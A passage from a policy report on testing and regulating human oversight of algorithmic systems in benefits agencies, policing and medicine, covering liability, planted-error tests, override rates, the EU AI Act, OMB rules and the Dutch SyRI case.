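The draft is less open to box-ticking than the checklist, because most of its duties concern facts an inspector can observe, such as the minutes spent on a file or the number of clicks needed to release a payment. But caseworkers could still leave a file open for 90 minutes while doing something else, so inspectors would also need to test whether caseworkers catch errors.

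### The moral crumple zone

Some failures will happen under any rule, and the overseer is the easiest person to blame for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The overseer takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues add that this shields the people who designed, bought or installed the system, who may have been better placed to prevent the harm.

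One example is the USS John McCain, an American destroyer that collided with another vessel in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer control of the steering without realising it. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw it. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers, though after surveying its crews it agreed to replace the touchscreens with physical controls.

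An overseer can make a serious mistake without being the only one at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes other failures. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes with nothing for her to do. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but misclassified her for most of that time, because Uber had not programmed it to recognise a jaywalker. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. Criminal responsibility fell on the driver, not the company.

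The same thing happens in decisions about people. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he didn't commit, after facial recognition software matched him to a grainy, badly lit image. Green recounts that the software's vendors and the city's police chief both blamed the people who had used it. They were partly right, because a match from such an image is weak evidence and an investigator should have looked for more. But according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the chief estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time. If a tool is that unreliable, the department's leaders have to decide what further evidence officers need before making an arrest. Detroit police also wrongfully arrested at least two other people after false matches, so one investigator's carelessness doesn't fully explain the problem.

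Williams received a $300,000 settlement, and Detroit changed its rules. The Week's *Why are facial recognition technology rules changing in Detroit?* reports that investigators may no longer make arrests or hold line-ups based solely on a software match. The restriction on line-ups covers the joint system. The software selects people who look like the suspect, so a witness may pick the same person for the same reason, and the two identifications will appear to confirm each other. But the word "solely" leaves a familiar loophole, because an investigator could add one weak piece of evidence to the match.

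Green argues that human oversight policies encourage this shifting of blame, because making frontline staff responsible for catching errors lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results. The EDPS recommends that after a failure, an organisation should investigate the alerts, procedures and training that allowed it, instead of looking for a scapegoat. A caseworker who had 90 minutes to read a file and ignored a payslip in it should still answer for the error, but not one who missed the payslip because they had only 18 minutes. The records in the draft rule would help to distinguish the two cases.

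### What liability law covers

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI obtain evidence and prove their case, but withdrew it from its work programme on 11 February 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). People harmed by joint systems probably lost less from this than it appears. Wilson and colleagues point out that the draft excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a human in the loop.

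The subject has since returned to the European Parliament. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. But members disagree about bringing liability rules back, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the issue divides the centrist groups that support the Commission's president.

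The EU has, however, revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It now counts software, including AI, as a product. According to Bauer, it also gives claimants access to evidence, and courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The deadline for EU countries to put the directive into national law is 9 December 2026. Five days before that date, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

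Where it applies, the directive largely prevents a manufacturer from shifting its liability onto the human overseer. If a defective diagnostic tool and an inattentive doctor together injure a patient, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor.

The directive will do much less for people who lose benefits because, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, it covers harm to people but not lost money. A hotel cleaner whose rent support stops because the program misread two payslips would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's right to compensation or national rules on the liability of public bodies. Even if the stop damaged her health, she would need to show a defect in the program to claim under the directive. Hilltop's caseload causes most of the office's wrongful stops, but it is not a product defect.

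Contracts might fill part of the gap. A firm that sells AI work backed by human experts could promise to pay its client if the experts fail to catch an error. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models how large that promise would have to be:

promised payment ≥ client's loss ÷ probability that the client can prove the failure

If an error costs a client €10,000 and the client can prove it only half the time, the firm must promise €20,000 for the client to break even on average. But a court may treat a payment of twice the loss as an unenforceable penalty. English law allows a payment larger than the loss if the clause protects a legitimate interest. Bauer suggests that keeping human experts able to step in could be such an interest, though he knows of no court that has accepted this. A contract like this also protects the paying client, which in a benefits case is the agency, not the claimant.

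### Sharing duties without losing responsibility

If a rule gives duties to both the provider and the deployer, each can blame the other. Chiodo and colleagues argue that closer cooperation between people and machines makes this problem worse. They distinguish between a person who can only let a machine proceed or stop it, one who makes a single real choice at the end, and one who contributes at several points in the process. They prefer the last arrangement for safety, because each request for the person's input reveals something about what the machine is doing. For example, if a caseworker had to tell the benefits program whether both payslips came from the same employer before it produced a score, the hotel cleaners might never be flagged. But when such a process goes wrong, it is harder to tell whose contribution caused the error. Chiodo and colleagues say this trade-off between explaining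 a decision and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable.

The trade-off is a serious problem for a court that has to trace one error to one cause. It matters less under a rule with separate duties, because an inspector doesn't need to know what determined the score in a particular case to establish that Hilltop allowed 18 minutes when the rule required 90.

Within an organisation, it helps to name the people responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code for companies that build general-purpose AI models. The code requires them to divide responsibility for serious risks into ownership, oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money and information. In the benefits agency, caseworkers would still decide cases, but the head of housing support, who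 has the power to hire more caseworkers, could own the risk of wrongful stops. The agency's board could oversee that risk, analysts could monitor the figures, and an internal auditor could check everyone's work.

The affected person should not have to work out who was at fault. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. But workers lost part of their compensation if one of the employers had gone out of business. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a worker could claim the full amount from any responsible employer, which could then seek contributions from the others.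 A similar rule for benefits would make the agency repay the cleaner in full and at once. The agency could then recover some of the money from the provider if the provider had known about the payslip problem and kept quiet.

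## How can a regulator test whether oversight works?

An inspector who confirms that a caseworker had 90 minutes for a file and a working button to release the payment still doesn't know whether the caseworker catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of tests. The simplest is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. The most demanding is an experiment in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count the bad outputs they detect and correctly override. A checklist is cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass it. An experiment directly measures how well overseers catch errors, but it takes expertise and money, and the result may not apply to another office.

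Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. This approach would miss an office like Hilltop, whose managers could tick most of the boxes and get a clear but wrong result. It seems better to decide whether to require an experiment based on how much harm a bad decision could do.

### Choosing the outcome and the comparison

Before anyone collects data, the agency should write down which outcome it will measure, how it will weigh different errors, and what it will compare the joint system with. The table uses the original 1,000 flags, of which 600 are on honest claims. It measures harm in units of one wrongful payment.

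| | Honest claims stopped | Fraudulent claims paid | Total harm if both errors count equally | Total harm if a wrongful stop counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every flagged claim | 600 | 0 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Hilltop | 540 | 5 | 545 | 2,165 |
| Riverside | 120 | 40 | 160 | 520 |
| Pay every flagged claim | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Riverside does best if wrongful stops and wrongful payments count equally. But its review beats paying everyone only if a wrongful stop does less than three times as much harm as a wrongful payment. If it does four times as much harm, the agency would do better to ignore its program and pay everyone, at least until fraudsters noticed. A test that compared Riverside only with Hilltop, or only with the program alone, would not show this.

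An agency that picks its weights after seeing the results can pick the ones that favour its existing arrangement. Langer and colleagues warn that, in hindsight, an organisation could defend almost any form of oversight as the best possible.

### Laypeople first, then practitioners

Green proposes that agencies assume oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. He also proposes that an algorithm be tested in stages and approved by the public before an agency adopts it. Developers first study laypeople using the algorithm in a laboratory, where they can find problems in the collaboration and try remedies quickly and without putting anyone at risk. They then test the most promising remedies with practitioners. The agency adopts the algorithm only if these experiments suggest that it will improve decisions and that people can oversee it as expected.

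The benefits agency could show several hundred laypeople closed claims on two versions of the screen, only one of which gives the reason for each flag. This would be a fairly cheap way to test whether the reason helps people notice a misread payslip. It would provide little evidence about caseworkers, who can ring an employer and have seen thousands of files. Green accepts that developers could go straight to practitioners, and expects testing with laypeople to become less important as knowledge grows. Such tests are useful for discarding bad designs, but a regulator should not accept success with laypeople as evidence that caseworkers can oversee the program.

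The practitioner stage has to reproduce the working conditions as well as the software. If Hilltop's caseworkers take the test in a quiet room with 90 minutes for each file, the agency will learn how they would perform under Riverside's conditions rather than their own.

### Reader studies in medicine

Medical imaging has an established practitioner test, the reader study. A group of clinicians judge the same past cases with and without the tool, and researchers compare their answers with the truth, which they usually know from a biopsy or what later happened to the patient. Because each clinician works both ways, differences in skill between clinicians don't distort the comparison. Researchers often leave several weeks between the two readings so that clinicians forget the cases. They also include a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see, because otherwise clinicians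 would have to read thousands of scans to encounter a few cancers.

The statistical analysis has to allow for chance in which clinicians and cases were chosen. If 20 doctors each read 200 scans under two conditions, their 8,000 readings are not independent, because all 20 doctors can make the same mistake on a misleading scan.

The maker of DermaSensor ran such a study. DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious patch of skin and rates the risk of cancer. The FDA authorised it in January 2024 for doctors who are not dermatologists. In the maker's reader study, 108 primary care doctors decided which patients to refer to a specialist.

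| | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers referred | 82.0% | 91.4% |
| Harmless lesions correctly not referred | 44.2% | 32.4% |

The doctors missed about half as many cancers with the device, but they also sent more healthy people to specialists. If 50 of every 1,000 lesions in a clinic were cancerous, then at these rates the device would lead doctors to refer about five more cancers and 112 more harmless lesions, or roughly 24 unnecessary referrals for each extra cancer. That may well be worth it for a melanoma. But a regulator who had chosen the average of the two rates as the outcome would have concluded that the device didn't help, because that average falls slightly, from 63.1% to 61.9%.

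Researchers can also score the tool alone on the same cases, which takes very little extra work once they have assembled them. A regulator of benefits software could ask for all three results.

### Why the workplace needs its own trial

Good laboratory results can disappear in ordinary use. The FDA approved the first software for marking possible cancers on mammograms in 1998, after promising early studies, and American clinics adopted it widely. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared nearly 500,000 mammograms that radiologists read with such software and about 130,000 read without it. The radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The software was not assigned at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that it did harm, but it shows no sign of the expected benefit.

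A pilot can begin with a silent phase, in which the program flags claims but nobody sees the flags. Caseworkers decide as before, so the agency can compare their decisions with the program's on the same claims. It can then randomise where the flags appear. The Dane County bail trial randomised individual cases, which works well if seeing the tool in one case doesn't change how the judge handles the next. A caseworker who learns from the program to check payslips will probably check them in every file, so the agency would do better to randomise whole teams or offices, though this would require more teams or offices to take part.

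During the pilot, a second caseworker should check each proposal to stop payments before it takes effect. The agency would use the first caseworker's decisions as its data, and the second check would make honest claimants less likely to lose their rent money because of the experiment.

### Planted errors

Everyday work reveals few of the errors that overseers miss. An examiner can put known errors into the queue and count how many the overseers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The EDPS checklist recommends regular "anomaly injections", with a record of each operator's accuracy and speed, provided the injections would not affect individuals or impair the operators' work. In the benefits agency, an examiner could copy the closed files of claimants known to be honest, change the names and add an incorrect flag,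 so nobody would be harmed if a caseworker stopped the payment.

Suppose a rule requires overseers to catch 80% of errors, and an office catches 80 out of 100 planted ones. The office has not shown that it meets the standard, because the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%. The whole interval would lie above 80% only if the office caught at least 88, and below 80% only if it caught 72 or fewer. Any result from 73 to 87 is inconclusive, so the rule has to state whether such a result counts as a pass or a fail. If offices have to prove that they meet the standard, even an office that really catches 85% of errors would need about 470 planted errors to have a four-in-five chance of passing.

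These calculations assume the results are independent. If only two caseworkers took the test, or if 40 of the errors came from misreading the same payslip, the true uncertainty would be larger.

A caseworker who rejected every flag would get full marks on a test made up only of errors. The examiner therefore has to include correct outputs as well, to measure the rate of wrongful overrides (f in the override formula). Testing oversight of an accurate program takes many correct outputs. If 1% of a program's outputs are wrong and overseers catch 80% of the errors, review reduces errors only if they overrule less than about 0.8% of the correct outputs. To be 95% confident that they stay below this limit, an examiner would have to show them about 370 correct outputs and see no wrongful overrides.

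Overall results can hide poor protection for a minority. Suppose 80 of the planted errors concern claimants from group A and 20 concern group B. If caseworkers catch 70 of the group A errors and 10 of the group B errors, the office catches 80% overall, but 88% for group A and 50% for group B. With only 20 cases, the interval for group B runs from 30% to 70%. An examiner who wants a reliable figure for each group should plant similar numbers of errors in each, even if one group is small.

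Planted errors can show only how well overseers catch the kinds of mistake the examiner already knows about. Nobody could have planted the hotel payslip error before someone discovered it. Crude errors, such as a claimant aged 200, would make overseers look better than they are, so examiners should base planted errors on those investigators have found by reopening a random sample of past decisions. Caseworkers may also become unusually alert if the program is normally wrong in one file in 100 but the test contains an error in every fifth file. Spreading 100 planted errors over 10,000 files avoids this, but if the program flags 1,000 files a month, the test would take ten months.

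### What an override rate can mean

Managers can calculate an override rate without running a test, and the EDPS checklist lists it as a possible performance indicator, along with the error detection rate. But the override rate alone is very weak evidence of whether oversight works. Each of the four offices below handles 1,000 outputs.

| Office | Program's errors | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors |
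|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate program, attentive staff | 20 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Poor program, inattentive staff | 200 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 196 |
| Poor program, vigilant staff | 300 | 250 | 230 | 20 | 90 |
| Accurate program, prejudiced staff | 50 | 250 | 20 | 230 | 260 |

The first two offices both have an override rate of 2%, and the last two both have a rate of 25%. A regulator who treated a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping and a high rate as proof of independent judgment would be wrong about the first and last offices.

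Green recommends that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities. Breaking the override rate down by group helps, but the agency needs other records to explain a difference between groups. Suppose caseworkers release 30% of flagged claims from group A and 10% from group B. They may be favouring group A, or they may be correcting the program's bias if it flags more honest people in that group.

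| What the agency records | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| The program's version, output and displayed reasons for every case | A change in the program and a change in the staff |
| The caseworker's own view before seeing the output, in a sample of files | Independent agreement and copying |
| Documents opened, calls made and time spent | A quick but informed decision and inattention |
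| The reason for each decision, including agreement | New facts about the claimant and general distrust of the program |
| Each caseworker's workload that day, and any request a supervisor refused | A careless caseworker and an overloaded office |
| The claimant's group, stored apart from the file | Even-handed overrides and prejudiced ones |
| The true answer, from a random sample of reopened cases | An accurate program and errors that nobody noticed |

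The last row matters most and takes the most work, because software cannot log it. The sample must include cases where the caseworker agreed with the program, since an audit of overrides alone would miss every error that people let through. The EDPS suggests sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

### Monitoring after launch

People's use of an algorithm changes after the pilot ends. Green cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores has shifted over time and that practitioners' responses depend on the details of each workplace. He also wants agencies to monitor whether staff start to feel less responsible for their decisions, which accuracy figures would not show. The EDPS recommends periodically testing operators without the system, which would reveal whether their skills are fading.

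The benefits agency could monitor oversight each quarter with 30 planted errors, some correct flags, and a sample of reopened cases. If caseworkers normally catch 80% of planted errors but catch only 18 of the 30 in one quarter, chance alone would produce a result that low only about 1% of the time. The agency should then look for a cause, such as new staff or a longer queue, before blaming anyone.

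A software update can make earlier test results out of date, but running a full trial after every minor update would be impractical. The provider could instead run a stored set of past claims through the old and new versions. If hardly any outputs change, a small check with staff may be enough, but if many change, the agency should repeat the practitioner test. An update that changes only the screen or the wording of the reasons also needs a test with people, because it can change what caseworkers do even when the outputs stay the same.

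### Discretion, test behaviour, small offices and gaming

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, and two experienced officials may reasonably disagree about whether a family's hardship justifies an extra payment. An agency can ask several experts to judge the same files independently and score overseers only on the files where the experts agree. It can also plant factual mistakes in discretionary cases, such as another family's income, which every expert would want an overseer to notice. Neither method tests how well the overseer exercises discretion in difficult cases, so a regulator shouldn't claim to have a score for that.

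People often work more carefully when they know that someone is testing them. The agency could tell staff that planted files will appear without revealing when, and compare how long they spend on planted files and on others. If staff take 30 minutes over files they suspect are planted and 18 over the rest, the test overstates their usual performance. Secret tests would avoid this, but caseworkers who discovered them might trust their managers less and become less willing to report problems.

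The cost of testing is a particular difficulty for small organisations. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without compliance staff will be unsure whether they are following the law, and may give up on AI systems. But exposing terrible oversight takes much less evidence than certifying good oversight. At Hilltop, about 58% of stopped payments are wrongful. If an investigator reopened 30 stops at random and found 17 to be wrongful, the confidence interval would run from 39% to 73%, and even 39% would justify intervention. Reviewing the 30 files would take 90 hours, at three hours each. Small agencies could also share a bank of test files, although each would still need to test its own staff.

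The organisation being tested also has reasons to cheat. A provider might recruit unusually good reviewers, and an agency might move its best caseworkers to the desk that receives the planted files or train staff on last year's errors. An outside examiner should choose the files and the staff, replace the files regularly, and keep some error types secret. A random sample of reopened cases is harder to manipulate, because caseworkers decided those cases before anyone knew which ones the examiner would pick.

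### Which laws and standards require a test?

None of the policies in Green's 2022 survey required an agency to evaluate people and the algorithm together before deployment. Medical devices are a partial exception. The FDA's rules for software that detects and diagnoses disease in medical images call for evidence that doctors read the images better with it, although makers can sometimes use other tests instead of a reader study.

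Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Its strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Even for these systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often both people accept a false match.

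Technical standards could supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by the time of the update and that the rest were still in development.

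A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. Germany's standards body, DIN, invited public comments on it until 7 October 2026. The draft's contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias" and others on overload, reaction times and overrides. The testing clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for sample sizes, pass marks and rules about who takes the test. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from BSI, Britain's standards body, the draft is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A provider might therefore test its own recruits and never the caseworkers at Hilltop.

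Criticism of the draft may take a long time to have an effect. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. It allows a draft that passes its public enquiry to skip the final vote, leaving comments for the next version. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

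Two logging standards are further along. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and its European counterpart had gone out for enquiry. The standards could help examiners reconstruct what the program did, but a log of the program's events won't show whether a caseworker rang the employer.

International standards work on human oversight is mostly guidance. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that a draft guide to human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was in its final ballot. A proposed standard on human-machine teaming, ISO/IEC 25880, would set requirements for how organisations run such teams, but in February its sponsors were still seeking approval to start work. An agency that wants evidence sooner can make a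 joint test of the software and its own caseworkers a condition of purchase.

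## When should regulators restrict a system that people cannot oversee?

If caseworkers fail a test of their oversight, the agency can hire more of them, retrain them or redesign their screens, and then test again. But sometimes nothing works, or the agency can't afford what would. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. An agency in this position can remove the human, remove the AI or give the AI less to do. The right choice depends on why it needed the human.

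### Four grounds for restriction

Some uses are wrong however accurate the algorithm is. If police identify everyone at a protest from camera footage, more accurate software makes the harm worse. A perfect overseer would not help either. Green warns that good oversight makes such a system harder to oppose, because the agency can point to its quality control.

Other decisions need individual discretion. An official who decides whether a family's hardship justifies an extra payment has to weigh conflicting aims and consider circumstances that nobody listed in advance. Even a perfect prediction of the family's income would not determine what the family should get.

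An algorithm may also be too unreliable for the stakes, or nobody may be able to check how reliable it is. At the hypothetical benefits agency, about three in five of the program's flags are wrong. The program may be good enough to choose which files a caseworker reads first, but it is much too unreliable to decide whose rent money to stop.

Finally, a system may depend on oversight that does not work, as at Hilltop. This matters only if the oversight is what justifies using the algorithm. Suppose a program that renews benefits makes fewer mistakes on its own than the clerks it replaces. If its reviewer never catches an error, that is a reason to remove the reviewer and keep the program.

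| Ground for restriction | Would a more accurate algorithm remove it? | Would better oversight remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The use is wrong however accurate | No | No |
| The decision needs discretion | No | Only if the person really makes the decision |
| The algorithm is untrustworthy for the stakes | Yes, if outsiders can check it | Sometimes |
| Oversight is necessary but fails | Only if the algorithm no longer needs an overseer | Yes |

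Agencies often answer an objection with a remedy for a different one. Green describes how Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, then responded to criticism by calling it a "second opinion" that a human must review. Human review might satisfy critics worried about errors, but it doesn't address the objection that the state should not ration help by predicted job prospects.

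### Discretion, trustworthiness and the burden of proof

Green proposes a procedure for deciding whether a government agency may use an algorithm. The agency first checks whether the use crosses a red line, meaning that lawmakers have banned it altogether. If it does not, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
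|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides alone or nearly alone | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

A rule such as "pay anyone whose income is below €1,500" leaves little discretion, while a standard such as "pay in cases of exceptional hardship" leaves a great deal. An algorithm's trustworthiness depends on evidence, not on what staff think of it. Rigorous testing must have shown that it is accurate and fair for the task, the outcome it predicts must be measurable, and its code, training data and development must be open to inspection. The higher the stakes, the more evidence Green would demand.

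The table is a good guide, but legislators can move a decision from one column to the other by changing the rules. If they replace a test of "exceptional hardship" with points for rent arrears, illness and children, the decision becomes easy to automate, even though families' circumstances vary as much as before. A regulator should therefore consider whether the decision ought to involve discretion, as well as whether current rules allow it.

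Green puts the burden of proof on the agency. It has to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and, if people will work with the algorithm, show that they can oversee it and that decisions will improve. Who bears the burden matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be. If the regulator had to prove that oversight fails, an agency could keep using the algorithm after an inconclusive test. Under Green's rule, it would have to stop. A written justification also makes it harder for the agency's leaders to later blame a caseworker for failing at a task that the leaders had no reason to think anyone could do.

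The agency would then have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green offers two models. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the American notice-and-comment process, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and justifies its final version in light of them. The Cambridge model is stronger because the council can refuse, whereas an agency under notice and comment has to respond to its critics but still makes the decision itself.

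Public approval protects unpopular groups less well. Voters who believe that benefit fraud is rampant may approve a program that stops too many payments, and claimants may be too few or too poorly organised to prevent it. The Dutch legislature authorised SyRI, a fraud detection system that a court later found to violate human rights. Approval by an elected body works best alongside rights that individuals can enforce in court.

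### Bans and their exceptions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI even when a person oversees the system. These include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, software that infers emotions at work or in education (except for medical or safety reasons), and systems that use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the text with the July 2026 amendments marked.

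The Act also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of their personality. The word "solely" leaves a loophole like the one in data protection law, but a narrower one, because the exception covers software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Having a police officer read each profile would not supply those facts.

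Under the EU's AI Act, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, but the exceptions are broad enough to make this more of a licensing scheme than a ban. Countries can let police use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs advance permission from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the results. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, the European Parliament had wanted a full ban. In its article *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, the law professor Douwe Korff calls the result only "an in-principle prohibition".

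Unlike an overseer at a screen, a judge who must approve a search in advance has time to consider whether it is justified and has no computer's answer to anchor on. But the judge doesn't see the matches, so prior permission does nothing about false ones.

American cities and states adopted stricter bans earlier, but several later relaxed them or let them expire. San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019. New Orleans followed in 2020 but in 2022 began allowing police to use it to investigate violent crimes. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, then replaced that restriction a year later with a law that permits it under conditions. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. A moratorium with a fixed end date can expire before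 the problem that prompted it is solved, so it would be better to end it only when there is evidence of a solution, such as a passed test.

Some police forces also got around the remaining rules. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years. A ban should therefore cover results an agency gets from others as well as software it runs itself.

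### A second reviewer or a delay

If a ban would go too far, a regulator can require two people to check the system's output, as Article 14 of the AI Act does for remote biometric identification. A recital to the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that one of them may be the person operating the system and that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

The benefit of having a second officer verify a match depends on how independent the two checks are. If each officer accepts 30 of every 100 false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only nine get past both. But both officers compare the same pair of photographs, so they may make the same mistakes. If the second officer accepts 80% of the false matches that the first accepted, 24 get past both. The second officer would add more by starting from different evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time. The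 Act requires separate verification but not separate evidence, and it allows the requirement to be waived in policing and border control, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

Regulators can also slow a system down without banning it, for instance by requiring an agency to give claimants two weeks to reply before it stops a payment. A delay achieves little if nobody uses it, so regulators should also require the agency to tell claimants why it is considering stopping the payment.

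### Withdrawal until the evidence is there

SyRI linked government files to find fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing and property. A model gave points for signs of risk, and people whose scores passed a threshold could be the subject of a "risk report". The government could keep the report for two years without telling them. The authorities used the system only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas.

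The Hague District Court held in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify linking files, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. They objected that nobody outside the government could check the model. The government described it as a simple decision tree but kept the risk indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt. The judges could not verify that description or tell whether the model was biased against poor people or immigrants.

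The government pointed out that analysts screened SyRI's results for false positives before issuing a risk report. The Hague District Court found this insufficient because the method for making the final selection was also secret. The court did not need to decide whether the analysts' involvement kept SyRI's decisions from being "solely automated."

The government lost because it had not made SyRI verifiable, so the case comes close to applying Green's burden of proof in practice. The court did not find that the system made many mistakes. The judgment also left the legislature free to try again with better safeguards, so the outcome was a withdrawal rather than a permanent ban.

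The United States has a more general withdrawal rule for its federal agencies. In April 2025, OMB, the White House's budget office, gave them a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI or "safely discontinue" it. AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for detecting benefit fraud, deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, or making determinations related to sentencing.

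The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment reviewed by an independent person within the agency, training for operators, monitoring, and a timely human review or appeal where appropriate. OMB's definition of a significant modification covers changes in the conditions of use as well as in the software, so an agency that cut its caseworkers from ten to two would arguably have to reassess the system. But agencies do not have to measure how many errors their overseers catch, so an office like Hilltop could comply without changing much.

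The definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would probably not cover Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on averaging people's annual income. A crude formula can do as much damage as a learned model, so the duty to stop should depend on how the decision affects people, whatever technique produces it.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet risk management requirements for high-impact AI uses. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed safeguards for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements.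 Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update. The rule thus led agencies to stop using some systems, but they could also comply by reclassifying a system. That may be right for an office assistant like Copilot, but it sets a worrying precedent for tools that screen people.

Agencies have since allowed for more exceptions. In August 2026, the federal personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In October, the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, even for prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026).

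OMB's waivers are narrower. An agency must show in writing that a safeguard would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, recertify the waiver each year, and publish a summary where the law permits. But the agency's chief AI officer again decides whether to grant the waiver, and because that officer's duties include promoting AI adoption, someone outside the agency would be better placed to refuse it.

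### The case for letting the algorithm decide

Restrictions can also harm people. Suppose clerks handle 20,000 benefit renewals a month and wrongly end 2% of them, or 400, while a program would wrongly end 0.5%, or 100. If a regulator bans the program because nobody can oversee it, 300 more people wrongly lose their support each month. The fair comparison is between the program and the agency's existing process, including its delays, lost letters and prejudiced officials. Green's burden of proof is open to criticism here because the clerks never had to prove that they decide cases well.

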